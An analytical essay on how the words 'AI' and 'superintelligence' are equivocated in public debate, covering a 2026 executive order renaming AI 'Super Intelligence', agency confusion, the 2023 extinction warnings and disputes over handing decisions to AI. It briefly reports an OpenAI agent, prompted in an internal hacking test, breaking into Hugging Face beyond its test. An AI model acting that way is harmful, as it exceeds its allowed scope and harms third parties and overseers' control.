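Hoes and Gilardi also found that answers about catastrophes and present harms formed two separate clusters, so people seem able to distinguish the two kinds of danger when headlines use the word "AI" for both. Respondents thought present harms more likely than catastrophes, with or without the warnings. This fits the claim by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or poor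 mental health.

These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, using rating scales on which someone can report worrying about everything at once, whereas a ministry with a fixed budget has to set priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. They could be right about institutions even if Hoes and Gilardi are right about the public. Researchers could test this by comparing how much governments and foundations spent on present harms before and after the warnings became prominent in 2023, although the release of ChatGPT a few months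 earlier would make any change hard to explain.

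## Public disputes in which AI changed meaning

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as "one type of AI". The same day, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, the White House's director of science and technology policy, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that a prosperous future depended on "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence". Kratsios, however, meant AI in general, because President Trump had announced the day before that "superintelligence" would be the government's new name for AI.

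Someone who ran the two uses together could argue like this:

1. Congress should ban superintelligence.
2. The tax office's spam filter is Super Intelligence.
3. So Congress should ban the tax office's spam filter.

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. This one looks valid because the same word seems to link the premises. If we replace the word with what it means in each premise, one becomes "Congress should ban machines that greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly every field," and the other becomes "The spam filter is a machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives that people have set." Together, these premises don't imply anything about whether Congress should ban the filter. Adding the premise that every such system greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field would make the argument valid, but that premise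 is false.

A reader can treat most equivocations this way, by writing out the meanings and then asking what extra premise would connect them and whether there is evidence for it. Sometimes the premise is reasonable, and the argument was only incomplete.

### Four common inferences

The argument that "language models only predict text, so superintelligence is a fantasy" moves from one kind of program to every machine that anybody might build. It needs the premises that no text predictor could greatly exceed the best minds in nearly every field, and that nobody will build a superintelligence in any other way. The first premise is harder to defend than it used to be, since an OpenAI model has proved a theorem about matrix multiplication that went against what many researchers expected, though mathematics is only one field. The second premise seems weaker, because it has to rule out every design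 that anyone might invent. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without training on text. Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, but he has spent years working on other designs, so he evidently doesn't think the goal is a fantasy.

The argument that a chatbot is dangerous because superintelligence would be dangerous works if the chatbot is superintelligent or has whatever would make a superintelligence dangerous. The second possibility is worth checking, because a system might have one dangerous ability and lack most others. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that this happened during an internal test in which OpenAI prompted models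 to attempt advanced hacking. The incident is good evidence that some current agents can do damage outside the test they were meant to stay in, but it isn't evidence about a shop's customer-service chatbot that can't run code.

In the argument "The system knows nothing, so it is harmless", the word that changes meaning is "know". When we say that a man knows nothing about cars, we usually mean that he couldn't repair one. Language models do know things in that sense, since they write software that works. When Goddu and colleagues deny that models know things, they mean that a model is a tool and has no grasp of the world. This would make models harmless only if harm required knowledge, and computer viruses do harm without knowing anything. Ignorance can even cause harm, as when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline.

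(A narrower version of this inference does work. A liar has to believe that what she says is false, so a system with no beliefs can't lie. But its false statements can mislead people just as badly.)

The argument that an AI system is nearly superintelligent because it knows a great deal needs a further premise, since an encyclopaedia also contains a great deal of knowledge and isn't close to superintelligence. The premise could be that a system approaches superintelligence as it learns more facts, or at least that other abilities come with the facts. GPT-5 is a counterexample to the simple version, since it did very well on general knowledge in Hendrycks and colleagues' test but couldn't store new memories. A defender could reply that successive language models have become both more knowledgeable and more skilled, so a model that knows more than its predecessor will probably be able to do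 more too. That is a fair expectation, but it doesn't establish how far models are from superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale can't measure that distance either, because it ends at the level of a well-educated adult.

### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

Trump has disliked the name "artificial intelligence" since at least July 2025, when he said he couldn't stand it and called the technology "pure genius". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces his later efforts to rename it. In December 2025 Trump suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he opened an online poll with choices such as "Extreme Intelligence", and three days later he told the UN General Assembly that he had settled on "Super Intelligence", or SI. On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super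 Intelligence* (2026), to put the new name into effect.

Hindustan Times reprints the order in full. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They must also "not acknowledge" the old terms. The order does not require them to change existing regulations, contracts or grants, and it does not bind private companies.

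Two of the order's reasons concern what AI can do. One is that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the field got its name. The other is that the most advanced systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, because they amplify human ingenuity and help people do things that used to be impossible. Trump himself mostly argues that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Hindustan Times article adds a motive the order doesn't mention, which is to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent wanted stricter safeguards on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

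The claim about history is doubtful. In their 1955 proposal, McCarthy and his colleagues imagined machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence and improve themselves. Today's systems are far more capable than any the founders built, but they don't surpass the machines the founders imagined.

Trump objected to the word "artificial", which is ambiguous. Artificial light is real light that people make, but an artificial flower only looks like a flower. Searle thought a computer's understanding was like the flower, while Cappelen and Dever think ChatGPT's is more like the light. The name "artificial intelligence" is compatible with both views. "Super Intelligence" removes the suggestion that the intelligence is fake, but it adds a claim about how capable the technology is.

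The main difficulty is that the reasons for the new name concern the most advanced systems, but the name applies to all AI. The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), a broad definition from 2021 that also covers a spam filter. As Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* points out, a technology that already counted as AI can now be called super intelligence without showing any new ability. Concluding from the name that the tax office had acquired a superhuman machine would repeat the mistake in the argument about the spam filter.

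The order's drafters seem to have noticed the gap. They gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" based on the capabilities in the order's opening section. He also had to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and to suggest changes to other laws that use the old term. The deadline was 28 November. By 6 December there seems to have been no public sign that he had met it, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the 2021 definition as current. He may still have met the deadline, since the proposal was due to the president, not the public.

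The definition would be hard to write. If it covers only systems that help people do what was previously impossible, agencies will have no official word for a spam filter, which they are no longer allowed to call AI and could not call SI. If it also covers spam filters, it won't reflect that new ability. Congress would also have to pass the definition, and Democrats will control the House from January.

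### Two vocabularies at once

Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded with his own order, dated 30 September. It requires state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government uses. California and the federal government therefore have different official names for the same programs, though only the wording differs as long as the federal definition stays the same.

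Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, made a more substantial objection on 1 December. Giella quotes him as guaranteeing that from next year Congress won't use "SI" for AI in general. He would keep the term for an advanced language model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, so his opinion has some influence, although he can't guarantee what 535 legislators will say. His rule would restore most of the older distinction. Its weakness is the phrase "close to", because a model that is close to superintelligence isn't superintelligent, and people disagree about how close current models are.

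Federal agencies are using both names. Giella describes a State Department web page that calls a supply-chain initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then says "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects in one part of the list had "AI" in their names. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review, adds that the Pentagon announced a project using the old terms the day after the order, and that the National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both. An immigration agency asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres. A reader who knew only the older meaning of superintelligence might be alarmed for the wrong reason, thinking the agency wanted a system far more intelligent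 than humans.

NASA has gone further than most in replacing "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. Space.com obtained an internal four-phase plan that covers style guides, job titles and software, and includes one technical change that will probably break connections with other programs. "Generative AI" becomes "generative SI". Staff may not write "SI, formerly known as AI", because that would acknowledge the old term, but they may still use the clearer terms "machine learning", "large language models" and "chatbot". One participant in an internal meeting objected that artificial intelligence and superintelligence were already separate things, and that a science communicator had a duty to say so.

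That objection seems right. Agencies can rename something without confusing anyone if the new name isn't already in use, as when a street is renamed and the post office forwards letters for a while. "Superintelligence" already had another meaning, and NASA's staff may not direct people from the old name to the new one. Capital letters and a space are supposed to distinguish the president's term from the older one, but the two sound the same in speech, and even the Federal Trade Commission has written "superintelligence" as one word in a press release.

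The problem is worse in speech. On 13 November, when a telecommunications failure had grounded all flights in the United States, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether an AI error might be the cause. Hendrix reports that Mullin reminded the reporter to say "SI" and then said that one couldn't rule anything out. Mullin had declined to rule out a fault in some scheduling or routing program, if the term is taken in the order's sense, or a superhuman machine stopping the nation's air traffic, if it is taken in the older sense.

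It is harder to show that the new name has confused people in measurable ways. The Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note explaining that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* compares two consecutive surveys:

| Does the business use it? | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November |
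|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

The name may not have caused the increase in uncertainty, though it appears to have. The Census Bureau's files don't show when the new wording began. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses at a time, in rotation, and that each one answers only every 12 weeks. The two surveys therefore went to different businesses, and it would be better to compare each group's answers with its own from 12 weeks earlier. If many owners had taken "Super Intelligence" to mean a machine that outclasses people, far fewer of them should have said they used it, but the "yes" figure hardly changed. The explanatory note probably helped, and NASA's staff may not write one like it.

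Lawyers' concerns are mainly practical. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a federal document that doesn't mention AI may be using the new term instead. A firm that searches new rules for "artificial intelligence" could miss one that applies to it. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* predicts problems if the federal term diverges from the one in state laws and international standards.

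In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make his term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably need a formal process that weighs the costs to companies, and that a court might find that compelling companies to use the term violates their freedom of speech. The SEC could act by telling companies that a rival term could confuse investors. But an investor who reads that a firm has "adopted super intelligence" is surely more likely to overestimate what it has bought than one who reads that it has adopted AI.

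So far, few people outside the government have adopted the name. Republican politicians used it in only about one in 12 of their online posts about AI, according to a Washington Post count cited by IBTimes UK. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg said "super intelligence" when they discussed their companies' third-quarter results, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls the new name "just marketing", and the ethicist Simon Coghlan says it exaggerates what AI can currently do. Even if Musk is right that superintelligence has arrived in the best models, the name exaggerates the abilities of nearly everything else the order covers.

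The new name may not even be good marketing. The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* reports a September poll in which 88 per cent of Americans were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. In his speech to the UN, Trump mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all", but he also renamed the technology after the thing most of those warnings are about. On 4 December he seemed to shift from one meaning to the other. He said the technology was super and not artificial, then said it "might be too super" at times and called for some care, a concern that doesn't fit ordinary AI such as spam filters.

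### The warnings of 2023

The best-known warnings that AI could destroy humanity didn't specify which kind of AI they meant. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement calling for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. ChatGPT was then six months old, and a reader who took "AI" to mean ChatGPT could reasonably have found the statement absurd. Most of the signatories presumably had much more capable systems in mind. A single sentence can't define all its terms, but readers most needed to know which kind of AI this one meant in order to judge it.

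In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter moved quickly from propaganda and lost jobs to the possibility of machine minds that might replace us. The step from today's models to those minds requires a premise, roughly that companies which keep training stronger models may produce one they can't control before they realise it. People can disagree about how likely that is, but it connects the two subjects, so the move between them is not necessarily equivocation.

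Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter concentrated on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and using other people's data without permission. Many critics have since made the stronger charge that warnings about extinction drew governments away from regulating the systems in use.

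Gebru and her colleagues could be right about which harms deserve attention even if the warnings distracted nobody. The stronger charge is that the warnings did distract people. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against this for ordinary readers. The evidence on governments is mixed. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, a year after the warnings, and most of the Act's strictest rules cover particular uses of existing systems. President Biden's October 2023 order covered models that might help people make biological weapons, but also housing discrimination and the treatment of workers.

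The critics' best example is probably the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which focused on the most advanced models. More than a hundred organisations and individuals complained that it had excluded the people AI was already affecting. A two-day meeting has a limited agenda and a short guest list, so attention to one danger left less for others. A legislature has years, so it can deal with both, although its staff and budget are limited too.

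Some politicians now make both kinds of argument together. In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, Sanders talked about jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy, and then about what he considered a bigger worry, the survival of the human race. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he asked for a pause on advanced AI and, separately, for a ban on superintelligence. Keeping those demands separate avoids equivocation, but some of his evidence doesn't support both equally well. He cited polling in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities, and someone can oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill without having an opinion about superintelligence.

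### Handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, people argued publicly about whether humans should ever let AI make decisions for them. Much of the dispute was about which decisions and which kind of AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. He argued that people could hardly expect to control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

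On 25 November Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI joined Wang in calling for people to stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

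Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is a good answer to anyone who infers that a person who approves of driverless cars also approves of a superintelligent government. A driverless car makes life-critical decisions, such as whether to brake for a pedestrian, but it is a narrow system that can only drive. The inference relies on two meanings of "turning decisions over to AI". The distinction doesn't answer the other part of the Axios report, which was about what some of his employees think of superintelligence. That part could be accurate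 even if he is entirely sincere.

Some cases fall between driving and governing. A government might use one AI system to decide who gets a disability benefit, another to choose which tax returns to audit and a third to draft regulations. Each of these is a task, and together they are a large part of what governments do. The United States has taken a small step in this direction with America.gov, a website that uses models from Google and xAI to answer questions about federal services. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, officials expect it to handle passport renewals and Medicare enrolment later.

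Amodei's mention of democratic processes suggests a better test than whether something is a task. One could ask whether an elected body sets the system's aims and whether someone has the authority and ability to overrule it. A passport website passes easily. A system that drafted regulations too quickly and in too much detail for anyone to read might fail, even though it was only doing its assigned task and nobody had called it superintelligent.

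Wang uses "superintelligence" in two senses. Hindustan Times, in *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, reported his view that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis marks the arrival of superintelligence. In that sense, people have already started handing tasks to superintelligence, but his warning is about something far more powerful. The word can now mean any program that meets a statutory definition of AI, a model that proves very hard theorems, or a machine vastly more capable than every human being. A pledge not to hand society over to "superintelligence" therefore means little unless the person making it specifies which meaning they intend.

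### The case for treating them together

Today's products are connected to superintelligence, because several companies that sell chatbots say openly that they are trying to build it. Meta had put the word in the name of its research laboratories before Trump's order. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that Altman has no plans to rename OpenAI but says the company already talks a lot about superintelligence and will continue to. One critic quoted in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) sums up the companies' message to governments as a $10 trillion mission that, if it succeeds, has a good chance of ending human life.

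Stated ambitions are weak evidence by themselves. Minsky was presumably sincere in 1967 too, but his prediction was far too optimistic. Companies that need investors also have a reason to make the goal sound close. Tom's Guide is right that describing an ambition is different from showing that one has achieved it.

Other evidence besides executives' statements connects current models to future ones. Sales of current models help pay for the next ones, and the Associated Press reports that the most advanced models now write their own internal code. This is beginning to look like Good's intelligence explosion, though nobody has shown that each round of improvement will be large enough to produce one. Someone who objects to current models because she fears what later ones will do isn't confusing the two, but she does have to show that the current models lead to the ones she fears.

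The companies' plans and their use of AI in research are considerable evidence of this for the most advanced language models, but almost no evidence of it for a spam filter or a hurricane forecaster. If work on current models makes a dangerous superintelligence more likely, that is a reason to watch or restrict the work, but it doesn't follow that someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is in danger.

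Legislators can apply this reasoning without settling what "AI" or "superintelligence" means. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced in July with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. The bill defines the systems it covers by cost and revenue, so it would not apply to a spam filter, even one called AI. Training must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

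But those thresholds apply to successful products, and the argument from continuity is largely about what companies build before they have a product. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.
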